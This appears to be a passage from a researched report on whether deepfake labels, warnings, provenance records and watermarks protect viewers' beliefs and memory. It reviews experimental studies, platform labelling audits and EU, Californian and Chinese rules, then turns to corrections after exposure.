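A label can only help later if people remember it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, using 204 participants and 51 short clips of Joe Biden, then US president. Of the clips, 27 were deepfakes that the researchers had made with an animated photograph and a voice-changing app. The words "actual video" or "Deepfake" appeared below each clip. Later in the same session, participants read the statements from the clips and correctly recalled the labels for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips.

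These figures are encouraging, but probably too high to apply to a social media feed. In several of the deepfakes, Biden said things few would expect from him, such as that nobody in the United States should own anything other than a musket, so a participant who had forgotten the label could guess it from the statement. People who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling the two kinds apart. The study also had no group without labels, so it is unclear how much the labels helped.

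The experiment labelled every clip, genuine or fake, which no platform does. It also did not test whether people who remembered a label ignored what Biden said in the clip. Nash's results suggest they might not ignore it.

### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky asked whether people can disregard a video after learning that it is fake. They invented a local official named John Carter and filmed an actor playing him, apparently talking to someone in a bar. According to the transcript published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, Carter admits taking a bribe and says the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. To make the deepfake, the researchers replaced the actor's face with another actor's.

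In the first experiment, with 175 people, one group read the warning "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" before watching the deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. In the warned group, 53.3% judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group.

The second experiment had 275 participants and added a general warning, which told people only that deepfakes exist. The third, with 223 participants, used an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. The table shows how many people in each group judged the person guilty because of the video.

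| Video and warning | Bribe | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, general warning | 82.1% | not tested |
| Genuine video, specific (false) warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% | not tested |

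In the bribery case, the specific warning reduced the share from 86.5% to 47.1%, still far above the 10.4% among people who could not hear the confession.

Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8% still relied on it to find Carter guilty in the first experiment and 44.7% in the second, where some had received only the general warning. In the burger experiment the figure was 50%.

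Some of these people may have been sensible, even though the figures make them look irrational. Participants answered on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and the researchers seem to have counted even "maybe yes" as agreement that the video was fake. Someone who thinks a video may be fake can reasonably think the man in it may be guilty. In the first experiment, this group's average guilt rating was also close to "maybe yes".

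Clark and Lewandowsky raise another problem, which they call "nested fiction". Carter is an invented person who appears in an invented deepfake. People watching a crime film consider the murderer guilty even though they know he is played by an actor, and participants may likewise have treated the confession as part of Carter's story. The researchers say they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed such confusion. The problem would be smaller with a real politician, because viewers would know things about them from outside the study.

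Whatever the explanation, a judgment of guilt is not a memory. A participant could remember that the confession was fake and still suspect Carter of taking the money, which would be a continued influence effect without any false memory. Similarly, Ana might always remember that the kneeling woman in a labelled clip was AI-made and still conclude from it that most Venezuelans were grateful.

A much larger study found the same partial effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some of these viewers saw a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be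 false. People who saw the warning about Carter had to infer that second point themselves.

Participants who were warned thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned participants did, but more likely than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. About half of the video's effect remained even when the witness had the bad reputation and participants were warned.

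Spearing and colleagues suggest that people held on to the accusation because they had no other suspect. If they are right, even a perfectly clear label is limited, because viewers can learn from it that a scene is fake but not what really happened. The study shares two authors, Clark and Lewandowsky, with the earlier one. It makes chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but it also uses an invented politician, so it doesn't solve the problem of nested fiction.

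### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can describe how an image was made or warn viewers that it may mislead them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. They used AI-generated images that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Each participant saw one post, either without a label or with a small banner below the image. Participants said whether they would share or like the post, did an unrelated task, then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

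The first experiment, in October 2023, tested four labels modelled on real ones. Three described the image as AI-generated, artificial and manipulated respectively. The fourth, headed "False", described it as reviewed by independent fact-checkers. The AI-generated label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, the manipulated label by 0.27 and the false label by 0.23. In the second experiment, in December, a label describing an image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

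These effects are modest. If half of the people who see an unlabelled post believe it, and belief follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations would lower the share of believers to about 44%, and a reduction of 0.34 would lower it to about 37%.

The AI-generated label did not significantly affect whether people said they would share the post in either experiment. The other three labels in the first experiment reduced willingness to share, but the effects were smaller in the second, and many were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People often share posts because they find them funny or striking, so it isn't surprising that a label can affect their beliefs more than their sharing.

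Sharing matters for memory because it exposes people to a clip repeatedly. If a label makes a clip less believable but people share it just as much, thousands can still become familiar with the scene, and some may see copies without the label.

All the images in these experiments were misleading, so the results don't show what happens when a platform labels harmless or accurate AI pictures, such as a careful reconstruction of Pompeii. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI label lowered belief in both true and false news headlines, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. Their own results hint at a similar effect, since participants said that the plain AI-generated label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it described only how the image was made. A history teacher who labels a good reconstruction as AI-generated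 may therefore find that students distrust the history in it.

### Warnings that leave the sorting to viewers

A platform that cannot identify every fake may instead warn users that some of what they see is fake and let them work out which. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested roughly this with about 1,100 people in the UK and videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Participants first watched an interview with Cruise to get used to his face and voice. Some then watched five genuine clips, and others watched four genuine clips and a well-made deepfake. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw only genuine clips (34.1%).

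A third group watched the same set as the second, but learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. Nearly half picked more than one clip, so they wrongly flagged at least one genuine video. Neither familiarity with Cruise nor confidence in spotting fakes made a clear difference.

The researchers asked the warned and unwarned groups different questions, so the study cannot show how much the warning changed detection. But most people who received a general warning still could not tell real from fake. Similarly, telling students that historical films contain errors did not help them find the errors.

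The alternative is to identify the particular fake, but this works only if viewers trust whoever identifies it, and they may not. Of the warned participants in the first bribery experiment who thought the video was a deepfake, only 42% mentioned the warning as a reason, while 62% mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual defects. As fakes improve, viewers will have fewer defects to find, and the label alone will have to convince them.

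### Genuine videos that people stop believing

General warnings also make people doubt real recordings. The best evidence comes from *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022). In the paper's first study, about 1,400 Americans watched an invented politician propose that doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw an actor's real performance and half saw a deepfake version. Some people read a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said.

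The warning made people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them more likely to think the genuine video was fake, by at least as much (0.73 points), so they became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

The second study used a real recording from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican and would probably be surprised by the promise. The share who thought the clip was a deepfake was 24.2% without the warning and 34.6% with it.

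At the end, participants said whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion. Those who had read the warning were 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer, correctly, that he had. For collective memory, this may be the most worrying result in the research on warnings, because a factual sentence about technology kept some people from acknowledging a true piece of political history they had just watched.

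The 14-point effect probably overstates what a news report about deepfakes would do, because the warning appeared directly above the clip and a reasonable person could take it as a comment on that clip. The warning also reduced the share of people who described Romney as supporting abortion rights when they listed facts about him in their own words, but by only 3.1 points. The studies date from 2020, when few people had seen a political deepfake. Today's viewers have seen many more, so a warning may be less informative to them.

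A formula from Lewis and colleagues helps show why indiscriminate suspicion is costly. It gives the chance that a video is fake when a viewer thinks it is:

chance of being right = (*h* × *p*) ÷ (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of videos that are fake, *h* is the share of fakes that the viewer recognises, and *f* is the share of genuine videos that the viewer wrongly suspects. In the essential-oils study, the warning raised the share of people who called the deepfake fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. For the genuine Romney clip, the share rose from 24.2% to 34.6%. These figures come from different videos, but they can serve as rough values for *h* and *f*.

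If 100 of every 1,000 videos are fake, a viewer recognises about 24 of the fakes before the warning and wrongly suspects 218 of the 900 genuine videos. After the warning, the viewer recognises about 35 fakes and wrongly suspects 311 genuine videos. The warning adds 11 correct suspicions and 93 mistaken ones. Both before and after it, only about 10% of the videos the viewer suspects are fake. If half of the videos were fake, the warning would add roughly as many correct suspicions as mistaken ones.

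A specific label does similar damage when it is wrong. In the bribery experiment, 89.7% of participants judged Carter guilty because of the genuine video, but only 65.8% did when it carried a false deepfake warning. A platform could make this mistake, and a politician could make the same false claim deliberately.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, studied the effect of a politician falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. Their 182 participants in Germany watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They then read an invented response in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. The deepfake claim made participants more likely to think the video was manipulated than the apology did. It also raised ratings of the politician's leadership ability, which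 were 4.39 out of 7 instead of 2.97 for one politician and 4.07 instead of 3.01 for the other.

In earlier experiments, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that such denials largely failed against video. The new result may mean that people now trust video less, but the two studies also made different comparisons. For video, the earlier work compared a denial with no response, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology for apparently being drunk at work. An apology confirms the scandal, so part of the gap may reflect the harm done by the apology. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the gap to doubts about the video. Those doubts still matter here because they came from a claim by the person with the most obvious reason to lie.

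### Fakes that nobody labels

Labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more believable, because users who see labels on many of a platform's AI images may assume that an unlabelled image is genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues call this an "implied authenticity" effect. The idea comes from research on text. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some false headlines, people rated headlines without warnings as more accurate. They called this the *implied truth effect*.

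It isn't known whether labelling some synthetic reenactments makes people more likely to trust unlabelled ones. In the experiments on AI images and fake confessions, each participant saw only one item, so the experiments couldn't test whether a label on one item affects trust in another. The effect would be most likely on a platform that labels enough fakes for people to rely on the labels but still misses many. After the Maduro raid, for instance, a user who had seen labels on four pictures of him in custody might have trusted a fifth because it had no label.

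Implied authenticity would make people trust unlabelled items more, while general distrust would make them trust those items less, and nobody has shown which effect would be stronger in an ordinary feed. The answer may depend on the notice, since a label on one picture invites comparison with the unlabelled pictures around it, while a reminder that deepfakes exist applies to everything on the screen. Spearing and colleagues found a sign that distrust can spread even from a specific notice, because participants who had read the warning also rated the voiceover about the witness as less reliable. But the voiceover was part of the same video, so it was fairly reasonable to trust it less.

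A test would need to show people a feed of labeled fakes, unlabeled fakes and genuine items. The researchers could then vary the share of fakes they label.

### Which notice works, and for what

To reduce belief in a false claim, the best choice at present is a label on the item itself stating both that AI made it and that it could mislead viewers. This combined label had the largest effect in the second labelling experiment, though "manipulated" came fairly close in the first. A plain "AI-generated" label lowers belief only a little and has shown no reliable effect on sharing, but it may be the only honest choice for an AI image that misleads nobody.

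Researchers have studied placement much less. Wittenberg and colleagues always put their banner below the image, and some respondents said they had not noticed it at first. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds before the video, which makes it hard to miss, but few people would put up with that wait before every clip. None of these experiments compared positions, so the case for a larger or earlier notice rests mostly on common sense.

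Specific warnings shown before a video reduced its influence, and so did labels shown alongside images. Different researchers tested them with different material, so comparing the percentages can't show which timing works better. The experiments give little reason to use general warnings, because these warnings reduce trust in genuine recordings and don't help people recognise fakes.

There is not yet good evidence that any label protects memory from distortion. People can recall a label minutes later, and labels partly reduce a fake's influence on their conclusions, but none of these experiments questioned participants a day or more later. Grady, Ditto and Loftus reported in 2021 that warnings about fake news helped only briefly and that partisan bias returned with time. The benefits of AI labels may also fade.

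## Provenance records and watermarks

A platform can label a clip "AI-generated" only if it knows that AI made it. Few viewers or moderators can still tell by eye, so companies and lawmakers want the file itself to carry this information. A *provenance record* is signed data, attached to a file, that describes how the file was made and edited. A *watermark* is a visible or hidden signal placed in generated media so that people or software can recognise it. A provenance record can help show that a photograph is genuine as well as expose a fake, but a watermark of this kind can show only that an AI tool was involved.

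### From the camera to the feed

The main standard for provenance records is called Content Credentials. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains it, and its members include camera makers, news agencies, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of police leading a protester away, and her newspaper posts it on social media. If everyone uses the standard, five things happen:

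1. The camera calculates a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel. It also notes facts such as the time and the camera model, which the standard calls assertions. It combines all this in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the bundle of assertions, claim and signature a *manifest*.
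2. An outside time-stamp authority confirms when the signing took place. The signature then remains checkable after the camera's certificate has expired.
3. A picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, which changes its hash. On export, the editing program adds a second manifest that lists the changes, refers back to the first and carries its own signature. If the location could endanger somebody, the editor can delete that assertion, and the new manifest shows the deletion, according to C2PA's guidance.
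4. The newspaper uploads the picture. Platforms usually make smaller copies, so a platform that wants to preserve the history has to read the record first and attach a new manifest to each copy. It can also show users a label or a button that opens the record.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the signer's public key and looks the signer up on a trust list. C2PA (2025) has one such list for signers and another for time-stamp authorities.

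An unofficial guide by imgkey describes two ways to link a picture to its provenance record. A hash is a "hard" binding, which any change to the picture breaks, while a fingerprint or watermark is a "soft" binding, which survives moderate changes. If a copy of the picture has lost its record, software may be able to use the soft binding to find the record in a database.

"Tamper-evident" describes these records more accurately than "tamperproof", the term news reports often use. Anyone can delete a record, but if someone without the secret key changes the picture or its history, the signature will no longer match.

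A valid record therefore proves that a specific signer vouched for the file's stated history and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the scene is what the caption claims. A camera will sign a photograph of a television screen showing an AI-made video, because it did take that photograph. The signer can also make mistakes. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it had not taken.

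A missing provenance record does not establish whether an image is real or synthetic, because the camera may be too old to create one, the photographer may have switched the feature off, or a website may have discarded the data.

### A signal in the pixels

A hidden watermark is embedded in the image itself. The most widely used is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google had by then used on more than ten billion images and video frames.

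After the generator makes a picture as usual, a second program, the encoder, adds a pattern of small pixel changes that people shouldn't notice. Later, a decoder examines a copy and estimates whether it contains the pattern, without needing the original picture or the prompt. The pattern can also carry a *payload*, a few bits of information that can help identify where the picture came from.

A stronger watermark pattern survives compression and resizing better but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a longer payload is harder to recover. Gowal and colleagues also consider attackers who try to remove or forge the watermark, and say that perfect security is impossible.

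Forged watermarks may matter for political memory because someone could discredit a real photograph by adding an AI watermark to it. They might not even need to forge one, because they could ask a chatbot to retouch a corner of the picture and then publish the result as proof that AI was involved.

A decoder can also find a watermark where there is none. To compare watermarking methods, the researchers set each one to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. Google may use a different rate in practice, but at 0.1%, an archive that ran a detector on ten million old photographs would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

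OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials records to images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The records give more detail about a file's history, but the watermarks are more likely to survive a screenshot.

When OpenAI's checking tool finds neither a provenance record nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, the picture may have lost its metadata, its watermark may have degraded, or it may come from an older model or another company's AI. People can also use generators that run on their own computers and add no mark.

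Fact-checkers already use watermarks to help identify AI-generated video. The strongest evidence in Full Fact's *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake* was a Google SynthID watermark throughout the pictures and sound.

### A clearance in Madrid

On 1 December 2026, two days after Spain's conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox won an election, an X user posted a time-lapse video of a tent camp disappearing from a city square. He wrote "From occupied to open before sunrise" and credited the two parties.

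The next day, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Madrid Encampment Being Cleaned Up After Spanish Elections* (2026) traced the clip to a TikTok post from 3 November, 26 days before the vote. A SynthID detector found a watermark and gave the result "made or edited with OpenAI". Two other tools, FauxLens and Sightengine, put the chance that AI was involved at 78% and 89%.

What appears to be the same clip reached far more people on Instagram. Erfurth (2026) reported in *Video sætter nettet i brand efter Spaniens valg*, an article for the Danish newspaper B.T., that one post had 5.5 million views, 369,000 likes and 291,000 shares within a day. Text at the top said that Spain was choosing a new president and removing immigrants overnight. One comment, "The world is healing", had more than 1,000 likes. The handle "@byfake" was visible at the bottom of the picture, but many viewers evidently missed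 it or didn't take it as a disclosure.

Police did clear a camp from Madrid's Puerta del Sol on 3 November. The clip showed an invented scene of the clearance, and later captions dated it after the election and credited the winners. A viewer could end up with a partly true memory that the right emptied the square within days of its victory.

"Made or edited" covers both a scene that AI generated from nothing and real footage that somebody altered, so the watermark doesn't establish what was wrong with the story. The TikTok post showed when the clip was made, which the detector's result did not, and the post would have disproved the caption even if every frame had been real. A provenance record with a trusted time stamp could have shown the date directly, provided it had stayed with the file.

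Someone also has to check for the watermark. Hardly anyone scrolling through Instagram will download a clip and upload it to a detector, and OpenAI's public checker is for images, audio and PDFs, with no mention of video. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of what people share online, which would let a platform catch such a clip on upload, though the platform would still have to show users the result.

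### How often the signals reach viewers

So far, platforms often don't preserve provenance records. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight major platforms. All eight removed the record, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and users had to click to open the description containing the notice. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

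That test used one video, posted once on each platform. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

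Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, said some of the differences between platforms arose because Meta marked its images with an older IPTC metadata tag, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which marks it picked up |
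|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's; apparently did not read C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's content, which may fully explain the 67%. If so, platforms could fix the problem fairly easily by reading both kinds of metadata. IPTC also recommends that AI companies add both. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

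These success rates come from an easy test. Indicator used well-known generators, most of which marked their output, and did not try to hide anything. The platforms would presumably catch fewer fakes from someone who wanted to deceive. The figures also count posts rather than views, so they give an unlabelled clip with five million views the same weight as one that nobody watches.

Platforms have since announced changes. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing automatic detection and tagging in November, and in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram has put more responsibility on the people who post.

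People who post AI-generated media may not disclose it. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Resemble AI of advertisements from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram. Resemble AI sells detection software, and its detector may have flagged some genuine pictures. Even if half of the flags were wrong, almost none of the remaining advertisers had disclosed their use of AI, and these were established brands with reputations to protect.

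### What people make of a provenance record

When a record does reach viewers, they may misread it. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures.

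Participants tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. A broken record means that the software can't confirm the file's history, perhaps because a website resized the picture. It isn't evidence that the scene is false. One of the researchers, Andy Parsons of Adobe, is among the standard's main promoters, so the team had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

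*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage et al., 2025) compared ten label designs in a study of 911 participants. The labels made people more likely to think a post was AI-made, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. How much people trusted a label depended on its design.

Participants in both experiments looked at posts because researchers had asked them to. In an ordinary feed, they might never open a record behind a small icon. Claes de Vreese, a professor of political communication, told Erfurth that people look at pictures on their phones for a "millisecond". He was exaggerating, but few people will read a record that takes two clicks to reach.

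Neither experiment tested memory. A provenance record could help memory in a way that a warning about fakes can't, because it attaches a source and a date to the genuine picture. Ana might remember the television interviews better if she could look up where and when the crew filmed them. But she would have to check the record, and it can't stop her from thinking of the kneeling woman first.

### Legal duties in the EU, California and China

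Three sets of rules now cover many of the companies that make generators, but they assign the work differently.

| Rules | AI companies | Publishers and platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Add machine-readable marks to generated content | Professional users of AI disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| California AI Transparency Act | Add hidden disclosures to images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Large platforms show users provenance data | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 1 January 2027 for platforms |
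| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and metadata | Platforms check uploads and label them | 1 September 2025 |

In a regulation signed on 8 July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to give generators on the market before 2 August four more months to comply with the marking duty. That period ended only recently, on 2 December, so it is too early to judge the effect. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

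A code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The code generally calls for several layers of marking because any single mark can fail. Under the July regulation, such codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

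The EU's definition of a deepfake is broader than the one used here. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines cover AI-made images, audio or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic clip of an invented riot in a real square would probably count because the square exists. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the Act allows a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

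The disclosure duty, however, applies only to people and organisations that use an AI system, and it exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone who merely reposts a clip hasn't used an AI system to make it, so the accounts that spread the Madrid video probably had no duty under Article 50. The article also doesn't require platforms to show users the machine-readable mark. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes as one of the measures the largest platforms may take to reduce risks.

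California regulates platforms more directly. An amendment that the governor signed in October 2025 requires those with more than two million monthly users to make provenance information "conspicuously available", as The Washington Post put it. Under the law, they must look for provenance data that follow widely adopted standards and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly remove such data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option of recording provenance data.

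In China, the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require platforms to label an uploaded file as generated if its metadata show that AI made it. If there are no such metadata but the user declares the use of AI, the platform labels the file as possibly generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected of being generated. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels.

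China's system covers the most steps between the generator and the viewer. But the third category depends on the platform's own judgment, and a platform under government pressure could use it to cast doubt on a genuine video of a protest.

None of these rules can solve the problem of unmarked content that is already online. According to the law firm Cobalt, the EU does not require creators to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. This exemption covers the fakes from the week of Maduro's capture.

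### Signing an archive

Nearly all of the historical record is older than any of these systems. Photographs from 1917, 1945 and 1989 have no digital signature from the camera, and no one can now give them the provenance record that a camera with such a system would have made at the time.

An archive can still sign its scans. The signature would show that the archive vouched for this file, with this description, on this date. If a forger later circulated an altered copy, anyone could compare it with the signed one. A time stamp from today would also prove that a picture predates any fake that appears next year, and such proof will become more useful as generators improve.

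But the archive would also be signing the mistakes in its catalogue. If Getty Images had signed its misdated photographs of the Winter Palace spectacle, they would have passed every check with the wrong captions, and users might have trusted those captions more.

Historians authenticate old pictures by other means, such as negatives, letters and other people's photographs. Several photographers independently photographed the man in front of the tanks in Beijing from different positions, and the AI-made selfie of him doesn't match their pictures. Checking this kind of evidence takes expertise and time, and it works only if the originals survive and people can find them.

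Newer collections can keep better records from the start. Starling Lab, a research centre run by Stanford University and the University of Southern California, worked with Reuters on *78 Days*, an archive of photographs of the transition from Donald Trump's first presidency to Joe Biden's. The project recorded provenance data from the moment the photographs were taken. Future historians will be able to check whether anyone has altered the files, but not what the photographers chose to leave out.

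Documentary makers may add synthetic scenes to genuine ones. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers and producers who find and license historical material for films, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. The group stresses the value of primary sources and warns against changing them in ways that mislead. It asks producers to keep a log for their own team of each AI-made item and how they made it, and to tell the audience about AI-made material through means such as on-screen text, a distinctive visual style or the credits.

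The guidelines are voluntary, and they can't control what happens to a film after its release. *In Event of Moon Disaster* (2019), by Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, shows a deepfake of Richard Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts will die on the Moon. Nixon's speechwriter prepared the speech in case the landing failed, but Nixon never gave it. The film-makers were open about this, but someone who sees a thirty-second clip on social media won't see the explanation. A mark inside each frame therefore protects viewers better than a line in the credits.

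### Witnesses without a signature

In June 2009 somebody in Tehran filmed the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, a young woman shot during protests against the official result of Iran's presidential election. The video spread around the world and became one of the best-known records of the protests. The person who filmed it stayed anonymous. Iranian state television later suggested that Agha-Soltan had staged the scene, but a doctor who had tried to save her, and who appears in the video, had publicly described what happened.

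Critics of provenance systems worry that if people learn to expect a signature, they may dismiss footage without one, including footage from those least able to provide one, such as dissidents, refugees and anyone with an old phone. The human rights organisation WITNESS raised this concern in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) and warned that data meant to prove authenticity could help a government find the person who filmed. The researcher Arosha Bandara described to The Washington Post a similar future in which people must mistrust all footage until somebody authenticates it.

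The standard's supporters can answer part of this. The record need not contain the photographer's name, and an editor can remove a location. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs each photograph with a one-time key, so outsiders can't use the signatures to link one person's pictures. Such tools have also helped witnesses. The app eyeWitness to Atrocities records when and where a user took a picture and protects the file from later changes. It supplied evidence for a 2018 trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that convicted two militia commanders.

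These answers deal with privacy better than with viewers' suspicion. A short calculation shows why the suspicion could grow as signing becomes more common. Let *a* be the share of genuine videos that reach viewers with a valid record, and suppose that no fake has one. If a viewer would otherwise think a video equally likely to be genuine or fake, then after finding no record they should think:

chance that it is genuine = (1 − *a*) ÷ (2 − *a*)

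If half of the videos of an event are genuine and no fake has a provenance record, the chance that a video without a record is genuine depends on how many genuine videos have one. If only 5% do, the chance is 49%, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a video is fake. If 95% do, the chance falls to about 5%. A viewer who dismisses videos without records would then usually be right, but would be wrong about a genuine video from a protester whose phone can't create a record.

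Platforms currently discard so many records that *a* must be low, and viewers can infer very little from a missing one. The danger will come if the laws and audits succeed. To judge a video without a record fairly, viewers would then have to consider who filmed the event and whether that person could have signed the video, which is a lot to ask of someone scrolling through a feed.

Archives can reduce the damage by vouching for footage that its makers could not sign. The Syrian Archive, which activists founded in 2014, collects videos of the war, many of them from social media. It preserves copies, calculates their hashes, and uses landmarks, weather and other videos to establish where and when each one was filmed. The hash can show that nobody has changed the archived copy since the archive received it, but not what happened to the video before then.

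## Corrections given after exposure

Most people who learn that a scene was synthetic learn it only after watching it. A label doesn't help someone who has already seen an unlabelled copy, so the remaining option is a *correction*, a statement given after exposure that an item was false, with or without the true account. If a friend had later told Ana about the wrong stars on the Venezuelan flags, that would also have been a correction.

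Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim, but according to *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation, belief generally stays higher than if people had never seen the claim. The remaining influence is often larger when researchers measure belief indirectly, for instance by asking people to explain an event.

### Why people go on using a claim they know is false

The usual experiment on the continued influence effect begins with 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* gives the example of a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one retracts it. Participants then answer open questions about the fire, and researchers count the answers that depend on the retracted cause. A retraction typically halves that count at best.

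Psychologists have two main explanations for why people still rely on a claim after it has been corrected. On the *retrieval* account, people store both the claim and the correction but recall only the claim when asked about the event. On the *updating* account, people understand an event through a mental model of causes and effects, and a correction removes one link without supplying another. They then prefer a complete story that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete.

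An invented example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a march ends with thirty people in hospital, and that evening a clip shows mounted police riding into the crowd. The next day a fact-checker announces that the clip was made with AI and no mounted police were there. A week later, someone who read the correction is asked why so many marchers were hurt, and answers that the police charged them.

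If the retrieval account is right, this person has not thought of the correction. A reminder should fix the answer, and without reminders the error should become more common as the correction fades from memory. If the updating account is right, the person may remember the correction and still have no other explanation for thirty injuries, so a reminder won't help much. A better correction would add that a temporary footbridge had collapsed under the marchers, which explains the injuries without the horses.

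Both accounts have some support. People can keep relying on a retracted claim even when they demonstrably remember the retraction, which a failure of retrieval cannot explain. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, a detailed warning about this effect reduced people's reliance on the outdated claim, and also giving them a plausible alternative reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Spearing and colleagues likewise cited the lack of an alternative to explain the result of their hit-and-run experiment, in which viewers of the deepfake had no other suspect.

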